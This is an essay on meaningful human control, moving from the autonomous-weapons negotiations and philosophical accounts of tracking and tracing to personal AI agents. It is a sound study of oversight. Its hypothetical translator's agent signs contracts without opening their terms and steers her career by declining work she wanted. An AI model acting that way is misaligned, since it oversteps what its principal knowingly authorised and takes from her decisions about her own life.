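# Meaningful human control: from autonomous weapons to personal AI agents

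## What meaningful human control means in the debate on autonomous weapons

Meaningful human control is a standard for deciding when a machine's actions still count as under human control. It comes from arms control, where campaigners, diplomats and military lawyers have argued over it since 2013 in connection with autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. To meet the standard, people must not only be involved but also know enough about the machine, have enough power over it and bear enough responsibility for it that its actions remain, in some substantial sense, theirs.

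Software now acts for private individuals with comparable freedom. A personal AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions for one person, using that person's accounts and authority. That person is the agent's principal, and the company that builds or runs the agent is its provider. For example, a self-employed translator might give her agent access to her mail, calendar, bank account and client contracts. In one morning, the agent could decline a rush job because her week is full, negotiate a rate per word with a publisher, sign the publisher's contract and renew a dictionary subscription. She would be translating a patent during this time and would learn what the agent had done at lunch, from a summary it wrote.

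The translator started the agent and can switch it off. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon with a recall function has the same power, and most of the debate about such weapons has been over what else control requires. It is an open question whether those requirements also apply to the translator, and whether anyone could still meet them once an agent is far more capable than the person it acts for.

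### The button-presser

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons for legality. In 2013 the British government assured critics that its weapons would always stay under human control. Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the government had not explained what human control consisted of, and called for "meaningful" control over each attack.

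The argument has two premises, which the political philosopher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later set out in a briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that nearly everyone finds it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a fire button when a computer signals, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not control the weapon either. Together, the premises imply that involving a person somewhere in the process is not enough. The quality of the person's involvement also matters, and "meaningful" was a deliberately open word for that quality. Roff and Moyes conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would also have left that quality undefined. They preferred "meaningful" because it is general and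 suggests something more human than an administrative box to tick.

A legal reason for tying control to individual attacks was that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, gives people duties in each attack. An attacker must tell military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and must take precautions to spare civilians. If someone activates a weapon once for a week of strikes across a province, nobody makes those judgements about any particular strike.

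Roff and Moyes named four elements of control. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Humans must exercise judgement and act in time, and be able to intervene in time. Someone must also be accountable to a certain standard. These elements divide control among several people and over time. An engineer is responsible for reliability, a commander chooses where and when to use the weapon, and a court may deal with what happens afterwards. On this account, much of the control happens before anyone activates the weapon.

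*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by the American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, starts from ordinary weapons and proposes three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, well enough for effective control in practice. The list does not require that operators be able to intervene once a weapon is fired, because a soldier cannot call back a bullet or an unguided bomb, and Horowitz and Scharre were wary of a definition so strict that weapons nobody objects to would fail it. They also reported a disagreement that persists. Some people saw meaningful human control as a new requirement on top of the law of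 war, while others saw it as a description of what that law already required of anyone who designs or uses a weapon.

### Control or judgement

The United States has kept its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. In a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, American officials explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. In their view, what matters is whether the machine carries out its users' intentions, and less human involvement sometimes achieves this better. For example, a homing missile hits the commander's intended target more often than a gunner aiming by eye.

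The two phrases differ in meaning more than they seem to. A person can control a machine from moment to moment or through limits set earlier, and can lack control even when the result is good. Judgement can be exercised just once, possibly long in advance, after which the machine may run alone. A translator who thinks hard on Monday about what her agent should do, and then leaves it to itself until Friday, has exercised judgement even if she had no control over what it did in between.

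Scholars have also treated human control as a matter of degree. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a person selects the targets and starts any attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects targets and a person must approve them. At the fourth, the person can only stop what the program has chosen, and at the fifth, the program selects and attacks without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted if-then rules to set the kind of shared control the law requires for each use of a weapon, based on the mission, the place and how the weapon carries out its task. The scheme is easy to apply to other machines. A translator might let her agent renew subscriptions without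 her involvement but require her approval for every new contract. However, the scheme leaves open whether a person who gives approval understands what they are approving, which was Article 36's original objection to treating a button press as meaningful control.

### What governments wrote down

The main forum for this debate has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging what sort of instrument it would be. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft, called the rolling text, and delegations worked through it over thirty days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026, he said at a preparatory session in September 2026 (United Nations, *Seventh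 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) does not contain the word "meaningful". It uses the compromise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side event at the group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

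Under the December draft, such judgement and control are "needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law, and states should ensure them through five measures. First, the weapon should operate under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Second, those responsible for its use should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects, among other things by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it may carry out by itself. Third, the system should not be able to significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, and the draft expressly includes changes through real-time machine learning. Fourth, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely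 manner, or it should have a mechanism for destroying or disabling itself. Fifth, it should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

Campaigners had called for several of these measures for years. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36 called for a ban on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force, and on systems whose conditions people cannot effectively understand. For all other systems, it wanted positive duties to ensure that users understand and are responsible for what they use, and that the time, duration and location of each use are controlled.

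Deactivation may provide less control than any other measure, even though it sounds the most like control. Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out to the group that a kill switch is useful only to the extent that the operator has time to use it. It added that limits set in advance become less useful the further ahead they are set. A person can judge whether civilian harm would be excessive only if they know the situation at the time of the attack, and in a populated area that situation changes quickly. An off switch on the translator's phone has the same weakness as a kill switch if she first hears of the publisher's contract at lunch.

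Under the December draft, states should also ensure, through realistic testing and training, that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and should work against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions throughout, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". By July 2026 the draft report also included requirements that a weapon's workings be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the International Committee of the Red Cross noted in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

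Even defining the weapon took work. A system that can select and engage targets by itself still counts as autonomous when a person has set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the Chair distinguished between personnel picking out a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation, and personnel naming a category and leaving the system to determine which objects fall within it. A system of the second kind remains within the definition. The distinction fits the translator's affairs rather well, since "Pay whatever invoices are due" leaves the selection to the agent, while "Pay these three invoices" does not.

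### What fell out in 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. Its path there was mostly one of subtraction.

The July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. The ICRC wanted it back as a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, because they remain military over time. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes it.

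In the last week the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Delegations spent much of an afternoon on the change, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel favoured it because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a running system, when people may also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and operational parameters. The United Kingdom agreed, because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use requires. Pakistan objected that, without "human" in front of it, "control" might come to mean something a machine does to itself. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same session, Human Rights Watch asked that "human" stay attached to both nouns.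 The new order prevailed, and both the Chair and Turkey used it when they described the final text.

The dispute over wording was also about whether a decision made beforehand can be enough. One proposed sentence allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly, provided they determine" that the expected effects of the attack would be lawful. Norway read this as saying that a determination before activation would be enough, whereas the law requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a determination made in good faith would become a substitute for control, whatever the weapon then did. It drew a useful distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. Ireland had suggested wording under which people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore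 answered that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive in seconds, and would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway replied that nobody need steer the weapon constantly, but if the law calls for a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the system at that moment. The ICRC said that humans have to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself.

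The limit on the number of engagements was also dropped from the Chair's proposals that week. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway argued that a cap on engagements, after which somebody must authorise the weapon again, keeps the outcome close to what the commander had in mind at activation. Delegations also disagreed sharply about the status of the remaining measures. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel called them tools that states may use where appropriate. The ICRC considered them a minimum, and already a weak one, because some require only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so.

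A further United Nations transcript shows that on 3 September the Chair deleted a paragraph that Austria described as covering manufacture. He explained that some states would not accept "shall", and that "should" would have weakened existing duties. He also softened the passage on understanding. Because understanding is hard to ensure, states would ensure only that the use and effects of a weapon *can* be understood. The requirement would then be that the weapon is understandable, rather than that a person understands it.

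States adopted the report by consensus but disagreed about what its wording requires. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase. It added that the rule about mission parameters leaves room for autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a human authorised earlier. The following week, Austria complained that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted, and that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Human Rights Watch was less critical in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), writing that the report does not fully reflect the progress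 made but suffices as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

The agreed definition can also leave it unclear what counts as the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, while the adopted wording only requires the components to be "operating together". In a network where one sensor finds a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, the components may change from one strike to the next. On Sari's reading, it may then be impossible to determine in advance what the autonomous weapon consists of, which makes it hard to say what people are supposed to control.

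The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and had warned that another round of deliberation would resolve nothing. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the diplomats reached what he calls a minimal consensus but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

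### Four criteria

Treaties therefore offer no settled standard for weapons that could be applied to a translator's agent. After thirteen years, governments still dispute whether meaningful human control is a standard or an interpretation of older law. Philosophers have defined it differently, by whether a system's behaviour tracks the relevant human reasons and whether its actions trace back to a responsible person. Yet the same demands recur from Roff and Moyes through the rolling text to the July draft, and they reduce to four that could apply to any machine acting for people.

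1. The people responsible can predict what the machine will do, at least in kind, and can hold it within operating limits: explicit bounds on what it may do, which for an agent means types of action, sums, counterparties and time. The machine cannot loosen these limits by itself.
2. Those people understand enough about the machine, about what they have asked of it and about the situation it is working in to make an informed decision. For the translator this includes knowing what she has authorised when she grants access to her bank account.
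3. They can intervene in time to matter, by correcting the machine as well as by stopping it.
4. Responsibility for what the machine does leads back to a person. Where it does not, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly answer.

The criteria are kept separate because, in practice, one can be met without another. The person pressing the button in Article 36's example can stop the attack by not pressing it, but understands nothing about it. Someone who lays a landmine may understand it completely and answer for it in court, but can do nothing about it once a child is walking across the field. A machine can also be predictable to its maker but opaque to the person who relies on it.

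None of the four includes a numerical limit. When some states found the control measures too demanding, the ICRC defended them by noting that they set no maximum area or time for an autonomous weapon's operation. The details were to vary with each case. A commander can at least use the law of distinction and proportionality to judge when an area is too wide. The translator has no comparable body of rules for judging how many contracts an agent may sign, or how many hours it may run, before she is no longer running the business.

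## Tracking and tracing, the philosophical account of control

The criteria from the weapons debate describe what a commander needs, but they do not explain why meeting them puts a person in control. Without that explanation, it is hard to say which criteria apply to a driver or to someone whose software answers their email. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the much older debate about when people are responsible for their own actions.

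### Guidance control

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for a decision that has causes, such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry, provided it came about in the right way. Other philosophers hold that people are responsible only if their decisions escape the influence of such causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the compatibilist view. This choice matters for machines because, if responsibility rested on a special power that only humans have, people would not be responsible for any decision they delegated to a machine.

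The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an act if the process that led to it, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

In the philosopher Veluwenkamp's (2022) restatement, a mechanism responds to reasons if it leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances, and to act on them in at least some. Suppose an agoraphobic woman sees from her window that someone in the street needs help, which she could give without serious risk. She accepts that she ought to go, but her phobia keeps her indoors. It would have kept her there despite almost any reason to go out, so she lacks guidance control over staying in.

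The mechanism behind a decision is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. This means she sees that her decisions have effects and that others may judge her for them, and has good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she is relying on chance, so she is still responsible for the result. Someone whose motives come from brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the mechanism is not her own.

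### From minds to machines

Fischer and Ravizza mainly considered processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on philosophers of mind who think human decision-making extends into tools and surroundings. They treated an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which a person acts, so Fischer and Ravizza's conditions apply to the person and the machine together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

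They borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define responsiveness for a machine. Imagine a viewer who sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. But rain has interrupted play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same two players. Play resumes and Federer wins this year too. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but he does not know that Federer is champion, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Nozick's theory excludes such cases by adding two conditionals to true belief. If the thing were false, the person would not believe it, and if it were true, she would.

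A system satisfies the tracking condition if it would behave differently were the morally relevant facts, or the moral reasons of the relevant people, different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A long run of good results therefore cannot establish tracking by itself, since all of them may come from conditions in which the right feature and the wrong one coincide. A system does not have to be perfect to meet the condition, and machines that work with probabilities can meet it. People have to decide how reliable a machine must be for its purpose.

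The tracing condition starts from the example of a drunk driver. When he hits someone, he may be too drunk to respond to reasons. He is still responsible, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

With complex machines, someone other than the operator often made the earlier choice. Pilots of modern airliners defer by default to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies. If such a system prevents a pilot from avoiding a crash, he may still be responsible, provided he could have checked beforehand whether it would let him do what he ought to do. But he cannot check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he did his part and one of them did not, responsibility traces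 to that person. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can make such checks.

In its final form, the tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

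### Controlling without operating

Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine. The military scholar Roorda argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon can stay under control with nobody involved in the attack itself, as long as commanders follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control a machine from far away and through earlier decisions. They are less confident that this works in practice, because commanders may be unable to understand a weapon's software and sensors even when procedures require them to.

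The reasons that a system tracks may be those of designers or legislators rather than its operator, so an automated car can be under human control while it ignores its driver's eccentric reading of the traffic rules. People can also gain control without changing the machine. If automated cars handle cyclists badly, a city can give the cars their own lanes, so that they no longer encounter the situations in which they would fail to track the relevant reasons.

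A person can also operate a weapon without controlling it. Article 36's button-presser causes the attack, but has no more rational control over it than the agoraphobe has over staying indoors. This can happen even when nobody is careless. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well, but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. No one person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

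Control in this sense does not guarantee a good outcome. A commander who uses a weapon in an unlawful attack because she knows it cannot comply with the law of war satisfies both conditions. The weapon tracks her reasons, though they are bad, and the crime can be traced back to her.

### The account on the road

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose automated driving as their first example outside war. In 2016 a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, classified a white truck ahead as sky. He was sitting at the wheel, which makes his case similar to the button-presser's.

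Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio placed the different kinds of reasons that people in traffic have on a scale from proximal to distal. For example, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She wants to leave it to get home, and she wants to get home to sleep before work. Each reason is further from the act in time and broader in content than the one before. Baum, Kiener and colleagues note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that a car can respond faultlessly to proximal reasons, braking and merging as it should, and still fail to track the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

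Engineers adapted this scale to the driving task. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, distinguishes moral reasons (respecting regulations), strategic ones (going home), tactical ones (overtaking) and operational ones (steering). The tracking condition holds when the car's behaviour fits all of them. For instance, if a driver wants to change lanes smoothly, the car should do so in a way she would consider smooth.

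The scale can also include people outside the car. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes how designers, regulators and society at large exert control from a distance, for instance by changing the system's design, while the driver exerts it from close by. For the tracing condition, Calvert and colleagues had already developed a method that scores how far each person involved can exercise meaningful control. These scores make it possible to compare systems, but they do not establish how high a score has to be.

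Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected designers to need psychological data on whether drivers can play the part that a design gives them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' own remarks. It compares ways of sharing the driving with automation, including one in which full control shifts between driver and automation according to whether the driver is turning the wheel. The study examines how far drivers experience meaningful control and which objective measures correlate with that experience. The link to objective measures matters for tracing because a driver may mistakenly feel in control.

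### Four properties for designers

Engineers could not easily design systems from the tracking and tracing conditions alone. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, van den Hoven, Veluwenkamp and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives four properties that designers can work on. It applies them to an automated car and to a program that scores job applicants from video interviews.

The system should have explicit operating limits and stay within them. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which their automation can work. The group added a moral side, which covers what the system ought to do, and called the combination a "moral operational design domain". A hammer, for example, can serve as a weapon, but its proper use is on nails. For a car, the moral side might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence, and these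 aims may conflict. Engineers can enforce physical limits with methods such as geofencing. Moral limits remain unclear, so the group wants people, rather than the machine, to decide when to depart from them.

The people and the machine should also have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. If the driver believes that the car is in charge while the car's software assigns control to the driver, neither is driving. In hiring, the employer and the applicant may understand a word such as "competence" differently, while the program scores something else.

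The people responsible need both the ability and the authority to control the system. The group adopted a rule from research on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be held responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or given authority over more than they are able to control. An automated car can break this rule even when the driver is formally in command. She may have final authority but be less able to control the car because she has lost track of the traffic, lost some of her skill through years of not driving, or been warned only at the last second. A manager who signs off the hiring program's list without assessing anyone is in the same position.

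Finally, explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility. Whoever makes a morally weighty decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if the machine carries it out. Investigators should also be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it, which requires records of those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, because it requires that others be able to find the responsible person, not just that such a person exists.

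The group considers each property necessary, but does not claim that all four together are sufficient. Every property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the case. The properties can help a designer improve a system, but they are of little help to a regulator who needs to know at what point control has been lost.

### Whose reasons, and of what kind

The tracking condition refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, which Veluwenkamp found ambiguous because reasons can be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is the belief and desire that move someone to act. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows it. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it will not rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

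Researchers on automated driving had mostly written about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control does. An addict who takes a drug because she craves it and believes it will satisfy her is acting on motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. Applied strictly, this view means that a machine serving an individual would sometimes have to go against what its user intends, and someone would have to decide what the facts recommend.

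The conclusion also makes it harder to assign responsibility. Several proponents of the account had said that the people whose reasons a machine tracks control it and are therefore responsible. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that normative reasons are the same for everyone, so a reason for the car's operator is equally a reason for its designer. On such a theory, tracking cannot identify who is responsible. If a weapon that always chose the option with the fewest casualties killed someone unjustly, we could not work out from that rule who should answer for the death.

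Veluwenkamp sees three possible solutions. Defenders could deny that reasons are the same for everyone, and so reject some widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer rely on theories of individual responsibility for support. Or, as he prefers, they could let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible, and use tracking only to judge whether the machine responds properly.

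Baum and colleagues defend a link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to people's roles. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her correspondence. She must keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution, and must make time for certain students as their supervisor. Even if such duties rest on considerations that hold for everyone, they bind her through her roles, so an agent that respects them is tracking her reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the account to cases where someone has such a role. That limit suits a person who delegates her own affairs, but it is less helpful for a car, because the driver, the manufacturer and the lawmaker all have roles that bear on the same manoeuvre.

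### Extending the will and offloading it

Wood (2026) objects that the tracking condition demands too much. In his example, a man sets his office thermostat to 72°F on a day when a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is due to visit. The man has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. A second thermostat uses machine learning to estimate how warm the owner feels, and lowers the temperature when he wears a thick sweater. Wood argues that the owner controls both thermostats, and that if the colleague suffers, the owner has been forgetful. Likewise, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. International law also does not require weapons to track reasons.

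For Wood, control depends on whether a machine extends its user's will. It does if the user knows it well enough to foresee what it may do and to narrow the possibilities beforehand. For example, an anti-tank weapon might distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent commander can control it by keeping it away from building sites and farmland, or by using it at night when farmers are at home, even though he cannot intervene after launch. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, where people set the rules, and the firing loop, where the machine applies them, and argues that people only need to be in the policy loop.

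Other systems lead people to offload their will onto the machine. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to a human analyst. The analyst makes every final choice, but he sees the recommendation first, and it frames his thinking. Once he trusts the software more than himself, he mostly defers to it. A machine that acts alone within limits a person has thought through can therefore leave that person more control than one that only gives advice.

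Wood assumes that users act in good faith and that people keep ultimate control over the machine's program. He says the second assumption rules out systems that keep learning during use, which seems slightly inconsistent with the example of the learning thermostat.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already answered part of his objection in their original account. They wrote that the relevant reasons depend on context, and that a system that cannot respond to some moral reasons can still be under control if it tracks those of the people who deploy it. The thermostat therefore need not fail the tracking condition merely because it cannot reason about illness. The two views still disagree about cases where the situation changes after the person has set the system running. Wood would say that the owner still has control and has used it badly, while on the tracking account the system may no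 longer be under control. Either way, the blame probably falls on the same person. The views differ more over design. On Wood's view, the remedy is better limits and better-informed users, while the tracking account also requires machines that detect when the user's reasons have changed.

### One phrase, many meanings

Critics can also object that the phrase is ambiguous. "Meaningful" may describe the human, so that only a trained doctor counts as controlling a program that reads X-rays. It may instead describe the control, as Article 36 intended, or the matters that people ought to keep deciding for themselves. The human may be a designer, a user, a government or someone whom the machine affects. That human may control the training data, the machine's outputs, or whether anyone uses the machine in a given setting. These readings can conflict. For example, a manufacturer may have a lot of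 control over a car while its passenger and the pedestrian in front of it have hardly any.

Defenders have replied in two ways. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, decline to settle on one notion in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024). They connect the phrase with the ideals that individuals should keep control and responsibility within complex systems and that society should keep some control over technological development. They also warn against overrating human control, since self-driving cars, unlike human drivers, cannot drive drunk. Calvert, by contrast, sees the differing interpretations as an obstacle to applying the idea and proposes common principles for every field. An open concept is useful for discussion, but using it to decide a particular case first requires specifying whose control over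 what is at issue.

Some of the criticism comes from Delft itself. *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that tracking requires knowing which reasons are relevant, and that no designer can know them all in advance. Tracing tends to rely on who caused an outcome and who knew about it, but those facts do not settle whether a designer should answer for a user's action that the product encouraged but did not force. Kuilman concludes that tracing also needs norms about who ought to be responsible.

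### The translator's contract

Applying the tracking condition to the contract that the translator's agent signed with the publisher means imagining changes to her reasons and to the facts, one at a time. Suppose she had promised a regular client, in an old email, to keep the first half of June free. An agent that tracked her reasons would have refused a June deadline or consulted her. If it would have signed anyway, the condition fails, even if she actually made no such promise and the contract is good. The agent should also have behaved differently if the person writing for the publisher had lacked the authority to make the offer.

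Distal reasons are harder to test because the failure may not show in any single act. The agent could decline every rush job from her oldest client, each time with the good reason that her week was full, until the client went elsewhere. Keeping that client may matter more to her than any week's schedule. Baum and colleagues describe the same problem in their example of the research leader's agent, which has a sound reason for each meeting it declines but, over a week, mostly turns away students who need supervision.

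The translator knows that the publisher will hold her to the contract, but she may not know that her agent sometimes accepts standard terms without opening the attachment that contains them. The provider's engineers may know this but consider contracts the customer's responsibility. Nobody would then satisfy the tracing condition, just as when programmers understand a weapon and only its commanders feel responsible for it. A clear warning from the provider could close the gap even if she never read it, because the condition requires only that she be in a position to understand. Her responsibility would then trace back to her decision to let the agent sign contracts when she hadn't read the warning, as the drunk driver's traces to his decision to drink.

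## What changes when the machine is a personal agent instead of a weapon

The criteria for control come from a debate about machines that kill strangers. The translator's agent writes emails and signs contracts, and the person it is most likely to harm is the translator herself. Some of the criteria apply easily to her case, but others depend on facts about armies that have no counterpart in private life.

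### An army and a translator

The dispute over autonomous weapons has been about selecting and engaging targets, which the ICRC calls the weapon's critical functions, and not about its many other functions, such as navigating and avoiding collisions. Because there are so few critical functions, a treaty can name them, engineers can test them and a commander can limit how often the weapon performs them.

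Personal agents have no equivalent of a weapon's critical functions. The software performs the same operation whether an email confirms a lunch or accepts a contract, but accepting a contract is far more serious. The seriousness of an act can also depend on the principal's circumstances. Declining a rush job matters little in a full week, but a great deal if the client was already thinking of leaving. Nobody can therefore draw up one list of critical functions for all personal agents, and even the translator's own list would need regular revision. However, most of her agent's mistakes are smaller than a weapon's and easier to undo, so she can reasonably accept more of them.

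The law of war predates autonomous weapons and binds commanders regardless of what they want. Years after a strike, a court can still ask what a commander knew and whether the civilian harm he expected was excessive. Most of what a personal agent does cannot be judged by an independent standard like this. If an agent accepts jobs for a translator, an inspector could use bank records and contracts to check whether it had overspent or broken a confidentiality clause. But to find out whether it had accepted the right jobs, he would have to ask the translator, and her answer might change between January, when she wants all the work she can get, and May, when she wants her afternoons free.

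The people in control also differ. The rolling text relies on training and a chain of command, and an army can keep soldiers away from a weapon until they have passed a course. The translator became her agent's commander by connecting her bank account. She is also its operator and, when it asks her whether to accept a liability clause, her own legal adviser. An army gives these jobs to different people, so a lawyer may notice an unlawful target that a commander has missed. The translator can turn only to the provider, whose engineers know nothing about her clients.

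A state buys its weapons, tests them and reviews whether it may lawfully use them, whereas the translator has a subscription to an agent whose underlying model the provider can replace overnight. Under the December draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. In an army, the human who intervenes belongs to the same chain of command as the person relying on the weapon. A provider's update also involves human intervention, but by an engineer the translator has never met. The rule would do little for her unless it required the principal to be the one who intervenes.

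*AI Agents are not ready* calls this arrangement layered control and contrasts it with agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, which assumes one principal and one agent. A personal agent takes direction from its user, its provider, the platform it runs on and the tools it calls, and the others' preferences can diverge from the user's interests. OpenAI publishes its own version of the layers in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

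### What control is for

In war, human control over weapons mainly serves people other than those who exercise it. It protects civilians from a machine's errors and a commander's indifference, and it ensures that somebody is held responsible for unlawful deaths. The commander's own freedom is a minor concern. If a weapon refused an order to bomb a hospital, the commander would have less control over it, but few people would object.

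Personal agents also need controls that protect others. If an agent accepts a deadline that the translator cannot meet, the publisher can lose money and will want to know whom to hold responsible. But the agent also makes decisions about the translator's own life, and she has a claim to making those decisions herself, even if someone else would make them better.

Suppose a small press offers the translator a novel for a low fee. She has wanted to translate fiction for ten years, but her agent declines and fills the following months with patent work, which raises her income by a third. The press finds another translator, the agent's records are complete, and the provider would take responsibility for any errors. Nobody has suffered the kind of harm that human control prevents in war, but the agent has decided what sort of translator she will be.

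The tracing condition might not reveal this problem, because the responsible person it requires need not be the principal. Suppose the provider had deliberately tuned its agents to prefer well-paid work. The refusal would then reflect the provider's reasons and trace back to its product managers, so it would be under someone's control but not the principal's.

Anyone who delegates gives up some of this say willingly. People let accountants and spouses decide things for them, and a translator who tells her agent to take whatever work pays best has made a choice about her life. Control for this purpose therefore cannot require her to approve every act, but it does require that she chose to delegate, can find out where the arrangement is leading, and can change it.

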